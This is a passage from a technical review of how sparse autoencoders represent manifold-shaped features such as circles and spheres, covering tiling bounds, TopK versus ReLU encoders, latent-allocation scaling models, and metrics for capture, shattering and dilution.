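The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat subspace, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band on the sphere whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions gives at most $kN^k$ such bands, which together have to cover the cap.

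For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many directions. This matches a direct count, in which keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere on a unit circle takes 16 directions, or 32 latents if activations can't be negative. For a feature that fills an eight-dimensional sphere, the exponent falls from 7 with one active direction to 1 with four.

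The cap assumption excludes many planted shapes, although Dalili and Mahdavi call it mild. A helix or a rippled circle is a curve that fills no part of a higher-dimensional sphere. With one active latent, the number of directions needed for such a curve grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve passes through. The bound therefore applies to circles and spheres, but would greatly overstate the number of directions needed for a rippled circle. Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to sums of several features with noise, by adding the noise and the interference to $\varepsilon$.

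The second result concerns the L1 penalty and a feature that fills the whole sphere. A dictionary with $d$ perpendicular directions that span the feature could reconstruct every point perfectly, but the penalty shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $\lambda$ along every axis. (Their loss halves the squared error, so the shrinkage is twice the $\lambda/2$ of the standard formula.) If a direction is added along the diagonal, its overlap with this error is $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, while each unit of activation adds only $\lambda$ to the penalty, so activating it lowers the loss.

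Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the subspace other than the axes also lowers the average loss, provided that $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$. They then consider a dictionary made of the $d$ axes and some duplicates. Turning one duplicate towards the diagonal lowers the loss however small the turn, so this dictionary isn't even a local optimum.

The proof guarantees only a very small improvement. For a unit circle with $\lambda = 0.1$, it guarantees a drop of about 0.0002 from adding the diagonal, whereas the actual drop, calculated from the geometry in the previous sections, is about 0.009. The theorem does show, however, that the incentive exists in every dimension above one.

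Both results leave out the encoder and assume that each input gets the best possible coefficients, which a one-layer encoder may be unable to compute. Dalili and Mahdavi also state that the second result doesn't cover TopK.

### Spheres and shells

Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss on spheres of different dimensions falls as the number of latents grows. They trained each SAE on a single shape for 12,000 steps, in batches of 2,048 points. The L1 term multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so the SAE could not avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations.

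On unit spheres, the loss fell gradually, and on the higher-dimensional ones it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss on spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.05}$, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowered it by about a fifth. The floor of 0.0975 at $\lambda = 0.1$ applies to unit spheres of every dimension, but the loss starts much further above it on a high-dimensional sphere. With latents along both ends of every axis, the mean L1 norm of the activations is 2.33 in eight dimensions, compared with 1.27 on a circle.

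They then let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, which turned each sphere into a thick shell. The loss levelled off early, at around two latents per dimension. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result on both kinds of data. Michaud and colleagues interpret the plateau as a basis solution, with one latent for the positive end of each axis and one for the negative end.

The JumpReLU runs are a less independent check than they seem, because they change the activation function but hardly change the penalty. They used a tanh penalty with a scale of 0.1. If it has the usual form, $\tanh(0.1z)$, it is nearly linear for activations near 1, which makes it close to an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

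The plateau is surprising given the theorem. A shell has points in all the same directions as a sphere, and the argument about the diagonal works at every radius between 0.5 and 2. With ideal activations, extra latents would keep lowering the loss, so the most likely cause of the plateau is the encoder.

### Why a narrow tile fails when strength varies

The following calculation is not from Michaud and colleagues, who give no mechanism. Consider a ReLU latent that tiles a circle of radius 1, firing within 15° of its own direction and reaching an activation of 1 at the centre of its tile. At radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$ from the centre, its activation is

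$$z = 29.3 \times \max(0,\; r\cos\varphi - 0.966)$$

The threshold 0.966 is the cosine of 15°. The factor of 29.3 is needed because only 0.034 remains above the threshold at the centre of the tile.

| Radius | Fires within | Activation at the centre | Activation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | never | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 15° | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 29° | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 61° | 30 | 2 |

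A 5% drop in strength stops the latent from firing, and a 10% rise nearly quadruples its activation. A JumpReLU latent avoids this amplification because it can output $r\cos\varphi$ unchanged above its threshold. At radius 2 its activation is then 2, as it should be. But it still fires out to 61°, so eight or nine of 24 evenly spaced latents would fire together and their sum would be far too long.

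A ReLU latent responds in proportion to strength at every radius only if its threshold is zero. It then fires on half the plane, so its tile can't be narrow. Adding more of these latents doesn't reduce the L1 norm of the activations either. Suppose an even number $n$ of them, at least four, point in evenly spaced directions. Exactly one of each opposite pair fires, and the sum reconstructs the point perfectly if each activation is $4/n$ times the point's component in that direction. The mean L1 norm at radius 1 is then $4/\pi = 1.273$ for every such $n$, so a plateau at two latents per dimension would begin at four latents. The same cancellation of $n$ occurs in higher dimensions.

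If this explanation is right, the plateau should come later for thin shells than for thick ones, because a small range of strengths leaves room for moderately narrow tiles. This is easy to check. Four hundred half-plane latents have the same loss as four, so a flat loss curve shows that extra latents don't help, but not that a wide SAE would leave them unused. Counting the active latents on a shell would show whether it does.

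### Whether TopK escapes the problem

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out the region of activation space where a latent can fire in each SAE design. For ReLU and JumpReLU it is a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK it is a union of pyramid-shaped regions, which separate inputs by angle. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar difference in SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points around the days-of-the-week shape and coloured each by its most active latent. The boundaries between colours were angular for TopK and straight for the L1 SAE.

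A narrow TopK tile works at radius 0.5 and at radius 2 as well as at radius 1, because TopK ranks latents against one another. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the encoder has no separate threshold for each latent. If the offset is also near zero, doubling the strength of an input doubles every latent's value, so TopK selects the same latents.

This holds for a circle on its own. In a mixture, the circle's latents compete for places with those of other active features, so a weak circle may get fewer places than a strong one. With BatchTopK, strength also matters across inputs, because a strong input can take places from weaker ones in the same batch.

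TopK can tile a shell, but whether tiling lowers its loss depends on $k$, because the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With $k = 1$, the error on a circle is the right-hand column of the first table multiplied by the squared radius, and adding latents always reduces it. With $k = 2$, four latents along the axes reconstruct the circle perfectly at every radius, so adding more can't reduce the error and could increase it. A latent's activation is the same linear function of the input whenever TopK selects it. This function gives the correct activation alongside either neighbour only if the two neighbours point in opposite directions, as they do when there are four latents.

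Two experiments by Dalili and Mahdavi seem to point in different directions on this question. In one, they planted a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise and used dictionaries of 256 latents. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept four latents active per input, enough for a compact solution on the circle. Both tiled the shapes anyway, as did a ReLU SAE. Since the compact solution already reconstructs the circle, the tiling probably reflects the surplus of latents: many end up pointing into the circle's plane, and the four active at any point tend to be neighbours. The radius barely varied, so the experiment didn't test radial variation.

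In the other experiment, each sample was the sum of four out of 256 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the TopK dictionary had 4,096 latents. The measure for each feature was the number of latents that accounted for 90% of the squared contributions within its subspace.

| Feature dimension | Latents per feature, $k = 64$ | Latents per feature, $k = 32$ | Variance explained, $k = 32$ |
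|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 47.1% |

With $k = 64$, the counts are close to two latents per dimension, the same as the plateau on shells. With $k = 32$, the budget is too small to cover four large features at once, and the 16-dimensional ones break up across hundreds of latents. They are reconstructed so poorly that this looks more like failure than orderly tiling. Hindupur and colleagues had warned that a fixed $k$ suits features that all have the same dimension, and the largest features are the ones affected here.

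But the dictionary may have been too small to show anything else. If the dimensions were spread evenly from 1 to 16, two latents per dimension for all 256 features would take about 4,350 latents, slightly more than the dictionary had, which would have left TopK no spare latents for tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi also give only the average squared strength of the features, so it is unclear how much the radius varied.

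Bhalla and colleagues come closer in one respect, since they trained TopK SAEs on a 48-shape collection that includes flat disks, where the distance from the centre varies. However, they averaged their measures of tiling over all eight kinds of shape, which hides any difference between a disk and a circle. A cleaner test would repeat the single-shell runs of Michaud and colleagues with TopK. If the argument from ranking is right, the error with $k = 1$ should keep falling as the dictionary grows, on thick shells as well as on spheres, while ReLU SAEs trained on the same shells stop improving at two latents per dimension.

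## Predicting how many latents a common shape will take

In a mixture of features, each latent that covers part of a circle could have represented a rarer feature instead. Bhalla and colleagues note that tiling becomes possible once a shape has more latents than its embedding dimension, but this condition doesn't determine how many it will get. Michaud and colleagues treat that question as a problem of allocating latents among features. They adapted a model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), in which a neural network divides its capacity among separate manifolds in its data. Brill uses the model to explain why larger networks improve along a power law.

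### The budget

Suppose feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and let $L_i(n)$ be the loss on that feature (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) when $n$ latents represent it. With $N$ latents in total, the best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If each additional latent on a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, then adding latents one at a time, each to the feature where it reduces the loss most, gives the best allocation.

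For example, suppose a circle is present on 10% of inputs and already has four latents. With the best possible activations and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, a fifth latent lowers the loss on the circle by 0.0105, or 0.00105 averaged over all inputs. When a one-direction feature of strength 1 is present, it adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no latent for it and 0.0975 if it does. If that feature is present on 0.1% of inputs, its first latent lowers the average loss by 0.0009, so the circle gets its fifth latent before the rare feature gets its first. A sixth latent on the circle would lower the average loss by only 0.0005, so the rare feature gets the next one.

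If every feature needs just one latent, $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common features. Michaud and colleagues note that this matches an earlier Anthropic finding that SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

The loss splits into one term per feature only if each latent fires for a single feature, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and different features' subspaces are perpendicular. The total squared error is then the sum of the features' squared errors, by Pythagoras's theorem. L0 and L1 penalties also add across features.

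Real dictionaries break all of these conditions to some extent. Features in superposition can't all lie in perpendicular subspaces. Latents also combine features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a sparsity penalty favours one latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for the colour and the shape. TopK has no sparsity penalty to divide among features, and because $k$ is fixed, the loss on one feature depends on which others are active.

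Training can also miss the best allocation, because some latents stop firing and never recover. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), up to 90% of latents in very wide dictionaries died without countermeasures. With them, the share was 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

### Two regimes

To see what happens as dictionaries grow, Michaud and colleagues rank features by frequency and assume two power laws:

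$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall off quickly down the ranking. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a shape falls slowly as latents are added, so a shape that already has many latents still benefits from more.

At the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount on every learned feature. The saving on feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting it equal across features gives

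$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Let $D$ be the number of features the dictionary learns. The last of them has about one latent, so $n_i \approx (D/i)^\gamma$, and the budget becomes

$$N \approx D^\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing, roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $D$ combine to give

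$$D \approx \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\, N$$

The number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents, but the proportion may be small. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one feature is learned for every five latents.

If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum settles at a constant. The budget then gives

$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

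The exponent is less than 1, so the ratio of features to latents falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, and 100 times as many latents represent only about 25 times as many features. With the constant included, a million latents would represent about 7,500 features, and 100 million would represent about 190,000. The most common feature would take a third of the latents.

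The total loss scales as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $\beta$ is larger and as $N^{-\beta}$ when $\alpha$ is larger. Because both are power laws, a smooth scaling curve is not evidence that a dictionary is finding new features at a steady rate.

### A single greedy manifold

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues calculated numerically, without training an SAE, how latents would be allocated if the most common feature were a manifold with a power-law loss curve and every other feature needed a single latent. With 100 million latents, the dictionary would represent only about 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents would go to the manifold.

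The original calculation uses $\alpha = 0.5$, with $\beta$ described only as much smaller than $\alpha$. Repeating it with $\beta = 0.05$ gives 2.9 million features, and $\beta = 0.1$ gives 3.3 million. The problem gets worse with scale. At $\beta = 0.05$, the share of latents used for other features falls from 11% in a dictionary of one million latents to 3% in one of 100 million.

If the manifold is present on every input, its 97 million latents still leave a loss of 0.40, while all the missing features together add only about 0.001. The missing features are also extremely rare. The three-millionth feature appears once in about 5 billion inputs, so a real training run might contain only a few examples of it. The model assumes unlimited data, but in practice part of the shortfall it predicts would occur even without a manifold.

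### The circle's own loss curve

With $\beta = 0.05$, halving the loss takes about a million times as many latents. A circle is far less demanding. Michaud and colleagues didn't work out the budget for a circle's own curve, but the geometry of evenly spaced latents supplies one. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and with the best possible activations, the loss is approximately

$$L(n) \approx 0.0975 + \frac{0.30}{n^2}$$

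The $n$th latent then saves about $0.61/n^3$. Suppose the circle is $R$ times as common as the rarest feature in the dictionary, whose one latent saves 0.9025. Latents go to the circle until $0.61R/n^3$ falls to 0.9025, which gives $n \approx 0.88\,R^{1/3}$.

The table compares this with the power law from the simulation and with the plateau at two latents per dimension that appears when a circle's strength varies widely.

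| Frequency relative to the rarest learned feature | Circle of varying strength | Circle of fixed strength | Power law, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 times | 4 | about 19 | about 370 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4 | about 90 | about 30,000 |

If the manifold in the simulation had the circle's curve, it would take about 9,000 of the 100 million latents instead of 97 million.

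The floor makes this difference because a circle gets close to it with only four latents. A distant floor gives much less protection. On the spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the measured slope gives a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and reaching the floor from a loss of 0.2 at that rate would take more than a million times as many latents.

The same geometry suggests which shapes could take too many latents. If $n$ latents cover a shape of intrinsic dimension $q$, the gaps between them shrink as $n^{-1/q}$, and the excess loss, which depends on the square of the gap, falls as $n^{-2/q}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is slow enough to cause the problem only when $q$ is above 4. Michaud and colleagues were unsure what would happen to a curve that ripples through many dimensions. On this argument, ripples make the curve longer but leave $q$ at 1. The rippled circle that spans six dimensions would take about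 1.7 times as many latents as a plain one, however common the shape was.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, found a similar dependence in trained dictionaries. They built 150 synthetic manifolds with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on them. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest dictionary size. They point out that fitting a power law without allowing for an error floor makes the improvement look slower than it is. The $\beta$ of 0.05 for spheres comes from a fit without a floor, so it is probably too low for predictions about much larger dictionaries.

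### Estimating the exponents in language models

Most estimates of $\alpha$ substitute the firing frequencies of latents for those of the true features. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs by firing frequency and fitted the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th most frequent. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The slope was −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

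They read these slopes as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, well above the $\beta$ of 0.05. But in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes imply a negative $\alpha$, which puts any positive $\beta$ in the harmless regime. A negative $\alpha$ can't hold throughout an infinite ranking, because the feature frequencies would add up to infinity, but it can describe part of one.

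Two other studies found steeper slopes. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) fitted the firing frequencies of publicly released TopK SAEs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Source | Latents | Slope | Implied $\alpha$ |
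|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 16,000 | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Michaud and colleagues | 32,000 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Ayonrinde | several sizes | about −1.0 | about 0 |
| Peter and Søgaard | 16,000 to 65,000 | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |

In the two TopK studies, the rarest latents were less frequent than the fitted line predicted. Ayonrinde attributes this to latents that are dying, so the drop may come from training rather than from the language.

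The budget also depends on how strong each feature is. Peter and Søgaard measured the average squared activation of each latent, which reflects both how often the latent fires and how strongly. The slope of this quantity was −1.03 to −1.27, equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 0.03 to 0.27.

All these figures depend on treating each latent as one feature, which is the assumption in question. A common shape covered by thousands of latents would add thousands of entries with similar frequencies and flatten part of the curve. A shallow slope could therefore mean that $\alpha$ is small or that the SAE is already covering such shapes with many latents. Michaud and colleagues also estimated $\alpha$ without latents, using the rate at which language models improve with size as a proxy. Published values gave them a range of 0.07 to 0.34, though they call the idea highly speculative.

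If $\alpha$ is around 0.2 or less, even the harmful regime is mild. With $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents finds 56 times as many features when $\alpha = 0.2$, but only 25 times as many when $\alpha = 0.5$.

The model can also be checked against measured scaling laws, since it predicts that total loss falls as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Zaher and colleagues fitted reconstruction error against dictionary size for 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In both models, the exponent dipped in the middle layers, then rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the network. Both peaks were within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent OpenAI researchers had found at the same relative depth in GPT-4.

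If common shapes with a $\beta$ of 0.05 dominated the loss at that depth, the exponent should be near 0.05, but it is about three times that, so the worst case looks unlikely there. We still can't tell which regime the SAEs are in, because an exponent near 0.18 could be $\alpha$, with $\beta$ larger, or $\beta$, with $\alpha$ larger. Most layers also had SAEs of only two sizes, with different amounts of training.

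### Looking for crowded decoder directions

Heavy tiling should be detectable, because latents packed along a small shape have nearly parallel decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by computing the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had a cluster of 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97.

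Michaud and colleagues examined that cluster in an SAE with 262,000 latents. The nearest neighbour of every latent in it was dead (it never fired in a sample of over 250 million tokens), so these pairs weren't dividing a shape between them. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before training killed one latent of each pair to reduce the L0 penalty, but they have no evidence from earlier in training.

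The absence of close pairs is good evidence against very fine tiling of circles, but weaker evidence against coarser tiling or tiling in higher dimensions. Evenly spaced latents on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, so the 19 latents in the table would stay below it. Directions have far more room in higher dimensions, so this check is most likely to miss the shapes that could absorb the most latents. Ten thousand random directions in an eight-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.94 to their nearest neighbour, and evenly spread ones are further apart.

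An SAE with 7,680 latents, trained on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, gave a different result. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a very close neighbour, which might reflect either tiling or duplication. The SAE used an L1 penalty, which is the same for one latent with an activation of 1 as for two identical latents with activations of 0.5. An L0 penalty is twice as large for the pair. The contrast with Gemma Scope may therefore come from the penalty rather than from a difference between images and text. Comparing when the latents fire would help distinguish tiling from duplication, since duplicates respond to the same inputs, while neighbouring tiles respond to inputs that only partly overlap.

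### What the added latents represent

A more direct approach is to compare a small dictionary with a larger one trained on the same activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) cautions that wide SAEs don't always use their extra capacity to learn a wider range of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They call a latent novel if adding it improves the reconstruction. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already holds much of the same information. They found both kinds in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, so larger dictionaries learn new features and also divide up old ones.

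*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a figure for the balance: when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent novel concepts. A single doubling can't distinguish the two regimes. If each novel latent is a new feature, a dictionary that steadily learned two features for every three latents would show a third. The exponent of 0.7 also predicts close to a third for a small dictionary in which nearly every latent still has its own feature.

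The other two-thirds needn't be tiles. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs resemble several latents in the smaller one, which suggests combinations such as "blue square". Some tiles might also be classed as novel. For GPT-2, they sorted latents in bulk by classing a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. A new tile halfway between two of the four latents on a circle has a similarity of 0.71 to each, barely enough to count as old.

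Following the share of novel latents over several doublings would be more informative. The share should stay constant if features grow in proportion to latents. If features grow as the number of latents to the power 0.7, it should fall by about a fifth at each doubling, and by the seventh it should be less than a third of its value at the first. Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, which covers seven doublings.

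## Scoring the result: capture, shattering and dilution

Even with complete records of the planted shapes, an experimenter needs a way to score how the SAE represents them. The usual scores pair each feature with a single latent, which works poorly for a circle.

### Why the best single latent is misleading

Eight latents spaced 45° apart can reconstruct a unit circle exactly, with only the nearest two active at each point, if their activations are right. Each latent fires on a quarter of the circle, so as a detector for the circle it has no false positives but misses three quarters of the cases, which gives an F1 of 0.40. With 24 latents, the best single-latent F1 falls to 0.15, although the reconstruction is still perfect. A detector that fires when any of the eight latents fires has an F1 of 1.

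Another common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it, MCC pairs decoder directions with planted directions one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs, ignoring sign. A circle has no single direction, but an experimenter could enter its two axes as the planted directions. The eight latents then score between 0.92 and 1, depending on their rotation, and the six unpaired latents don't affect the score. Four latents at right angles are a more compact solution, but they score between 0.71 and 1. MCC can therefore rank the more fragmented dictionary higher because of an arbitrary rotation.

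*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses MCC and F1 as the ground truth for validating other SAE metrics. That is reasonable for one-direction features, but both scores would be misleading for an SAE on data that contained circles.

Reconstruction error cannot replace a direct measure of whether the dictionary recovered the planted features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), four SAE designs trained on sums of 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions explained 67% to 73% of the variance, but three of them recovered almost none of the directions.

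### Definitions

Bhalla and colleagues replace the single latent with a group. An SAE captures a shape of embedding dimension $k_i$ if some fixed set $S$ of at most $k_i$ latents satisfies

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the shape}$$

The same few latents have to work everywhere on the shape, with activations that change smoothly as the point moves.

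Tiling, the alternative to capture, has two forms. In shattering, different points on the shape activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, so each latent covers its own patch. In dilution, these sets overlap heavily, but no group of $k_i$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole shape. Several latents encode each region in parallel, and the total number of latents can be ten times the embedding dimension.

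The definition of capture is too strict for a centred shape, whose points average to zero. Activations can't be negative, so any latent that fires has a positive average activation. If $k_i$ latents point in independent directions and any of them fire, the sum of their contributions can't average to zero. In a mixture, where shifting the offset doesn't help, the closest substitute is the basis solution, which uses two latents per dimension. Two latents can still capture an off-centre segment.

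### Four measures

Restricted R² tests the definition directly. For each planted shape, Bhalla and colleagues:

1. run the evaluation samples through the SAE and keep those in which the shape is active;
2. find the decoder direction that explains most of the shape's true contribution, subtract what it explains, and repeat until they have $n$ latents;
3. set all other activations to zero, decode, and compute the share of the shape's variance that the result explains.

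They do this for $n$ from $k_i - 2$ to $k_i + 2$. A score near 1 at $n = k_i$ indicates capture.

Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of the shape's points. The count excludes each latent's weakest tenth of activations and any latent with fewer than 30 firings. The 10% cut-off helps to exclude latents that belong to other shapes, because in the 48-shape collection any other given shape is present on only 6.4% of a circle's samples.

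Receptive-field spread measures how much of the shape a typical latent covers. Each latent in the support has an average distance between all pairs of points where it fires. The spread is the median of these averages divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. A value near 0 means the latents are local, and a value of 1 means they fire everywhere.

Signed cohesion uses the couplings $J_{ab}$ from a statistical model of which latents fire together. A positive coupling means that two latents tend to fire together and a negative one that they exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. For a group $G$, the cohesion is the average sign over all pairs:

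$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

For a chosen threshold $\tau$, Bhalla and colleagues classify a group as follows:

| Outcome | Group size | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k_i$ | at least $\tau$ |
| Shattering | much larger than $k_i$ | at most $-\tau$ |
| Dilution | much larger than $k_i$ | between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

### The measures on a toy circle

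The next table applies these measures to an off-centre segment and to four ways of representing a circle. The last three rows use the same eight evenly spaced directions and differ only in when the latents fire. For simplicity, the spread leaves out the filter on weak activations. A pair of latents counts as positive if it fires together more often than by chance, in data where the shape is present in one in 12 samples.

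| Representation | R², $n = 2$ | R², all latents | Support size | Spread | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre segment, one latent at each end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Circle, four latents along the axes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.73 | +0.33 |
| Circle, eight latents, one active | 0.24 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Circle, eight latents, two active | 0.32 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
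| Circle, eight latents, four active | 0.38 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.73 | +0.71 |

The segment is clearly captured, and the circle with one active latent is clearly shattered. The other rows are harder to classify.

The four latents along the axes are the compact solution for a centred circle, but their restricted R² at $n = 2$ is only 0.50. Without an offset, no two latents could exceed 0.75. Raising $n$ to 4 may not help, because the selection step ignores sign. Once it has picked one latent on each axis, no residual remains in the plane, so it has no basis for picking the two opposite latents, which hold the other half of the variance. In a trained SAE, the latents' directions lie slightly outside the plane, so tiny residuals would determine the next picks. Choosing each latent by how much its actual activations improve the score would fix this.

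With four of eight latents active, the circle would ordinarily be called diluted, but a large group with a cohesion of +0.71 meets none of the three definitions unless $\tau$ is above 0.71. A fitted model could give a lower cohesion, since it discounts pairs that fire together only because other latents link them. Bhalla and colleagues do not specify a value for $\tau$, and the row with two active latents counts as shattering if $\tau$ is 0.4 and as dilution if it is 0.5.

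Support size fails on finer tilings. If twelve latents tile a circle with one active at a time, each fires on 8.3% of the points, which is below the 10% cut-off. The support size is then zero, even though the circle is completely shattered.

### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from certain properties of the dictionary. The main one is low coherence, where coherence is the largest overlap between any two decoder directions, ignoring sign:

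$$\mu = \max_{a \ne b} |d_a \cdot d_b|$$

The theorem assumes that:

- the dictionary contains a set $S$ of exactly $k_i$ latents that span the shape's subspace;
- $\mu < 1/(2k_i - 1)$;
- the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape to within an error $\eta$.

An idealised sparse decoder using this dictionary then captures the shape, with an error of at most a constant times $\eta$. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/7 for a torus that needs four dimensions.

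The coherence condition prevents other latents from standing in for the right ones. Suppose a point has correct coefficients $c$ on the latents in $S$, and some other code $z$ also uses at most $k_i$ latents and reconstructs the point to within $\eta$. The two codes differ on at most $2k_i$ latents, and directions with low coherence can't cancel one another, so

$$\lVert z - c \rVert \le \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1 - (2k_i - 1)\mu}}$$

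For a circle with $\mu = 0.2$, the right-hand side is $1.6\,\eta$, so any accurate code with two latents is nearly the correct one. The appendix makes a similar claim for every accurate code, however many latents it uses, but that can't be right in general, because a dictionary of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can usually rebuild a point exactly without using any latent in $S$.

The condition also excludes most of the dictionaries of interest. Neighbouring latents in the eight-latent circle have an overlap of 0.71, and opposite latents have an overlap of 1 because $\mu$ ignores sign. Any three directions in a plane include two with an overlap of at least 0.5, so a dictionary that meets the condition has at most two latents in the circle's plane. With non-negative activations, those two can reconstruct only the points in a wedge of the plane. The theorem therefore shows what a well-arranged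 dictionary would allow, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

It is also of little use for the 48-shape collection. Random frames overlap, so even a dictionary with one perfect axis per planted dimension would have a coherence of about 1/3, and roughly one pair of axes in ten would exceed the limit for a torus. Treating four active shapes as one combined shape lowers the limit to 0.05, because together they need about 10.5 dimensions on average. No dictionary of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can meet that limit, since at least one pair must overlap by 0.077 or more.

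### Idealised decoders and trained encoders

The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). At each step, it picks the latent that best matches what remains of the input, then recalculates all the coefficients. Its coefficients can be negative, so two perpendicular latents are enough for a centred circle. When the coherence condition holds, OMP is certain to pick the latents in $S$ for any point on the shape.

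A trained encoder has none of these advantages. It calculates every activation in one step, can't correct a choice after seeing what remains, and can't output negative values. Researchers call the resulting loss the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have this gap if there are more features than dimensions and inputs can combine two or more features. Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions. The encoder must produce three numbers from two, so before the nonlinearity its outputs all lie in a plane, and no simple nonlinearity can move them all to the correct codes.

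The proof covers all sufficiently sparse inputs and doesn't give the size of the gap for a particular shape, but the gap can be calculated for the eight-latent circle. OMP reconstructs every point exactly with two latents. A TopK encoder with two active latents leaves at least 3.4% of the variance unexplained, because each latent has to use the same linear function whichever neighbour is active. With one active latent, 5.0% is unexplained, so the second latent reduces the error by at most about 1.6 percentage points.

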